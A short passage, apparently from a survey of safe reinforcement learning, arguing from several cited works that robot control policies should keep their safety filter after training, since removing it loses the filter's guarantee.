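They therefore recommend keeping the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this with a proof that training with a filter need not reduce the best achievable safe return if the filter prevents every violation, intervenes as little as possible, and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for competitive games, also uses the same filter in training and in play, so the policy learns to choose actions the filter rarely has to change.

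Engineers who remove the filter after training also lose its guarantee. *HULK* (2026) describes a control system for humanoid robots that uses a filter and a correction penalty only during training, and states that the resulting policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee. Engineers therefore have to test such a policy without the filter.
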